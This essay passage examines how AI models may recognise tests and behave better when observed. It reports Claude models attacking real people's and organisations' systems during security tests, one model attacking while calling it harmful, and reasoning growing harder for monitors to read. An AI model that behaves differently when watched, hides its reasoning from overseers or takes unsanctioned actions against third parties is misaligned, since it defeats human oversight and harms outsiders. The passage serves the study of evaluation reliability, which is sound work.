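A model may behave well in a test because it is aligned, or because it can tell that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests. If it never recognises tests, it probably misbehaves about 2% of the time in similar real situations. But if it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in all of those, it misbehaves in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and might do the same in real use. A stronger model may recognise more tests, so it could score better than a weaker one even if its goals are no better.

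Researchers face this problem when they interpret the attack on a real software project during a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

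The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, to test whether it had attacked because it thought everything was part of the exercise. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. So a model can correctly say that an action is harmful and still take it. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. It's unclear from the lower attack rate whether Anthropic's training improved them or they became better at spotting the institute's scenario.

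Researchers could look only at runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, but models can recognise a test without writing that down. They are also getting better at reasoning without writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unwritten reasoning also weakens Garriga-Alonso's reply to Hubinger, which relied partly on finding signs of sabotage in what a model writes.

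A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet. These cases are weaker evidence of bad intentions than the British one, because Claude had been misinformed about where it was. They do show that a model can't be relied on to behave safely in real situations that it mistakes for tests.

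Anthropic also had trouble finding out how often this had happened. It found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. That finding depends on how well the search worked, and the search relied partly on the same family of models it was checking.

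Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity. These might reveal that a model classifies a situation as a test even when its output doesn't mention this. But as with alignment tests, researchers can check the readings only on models they can already build.
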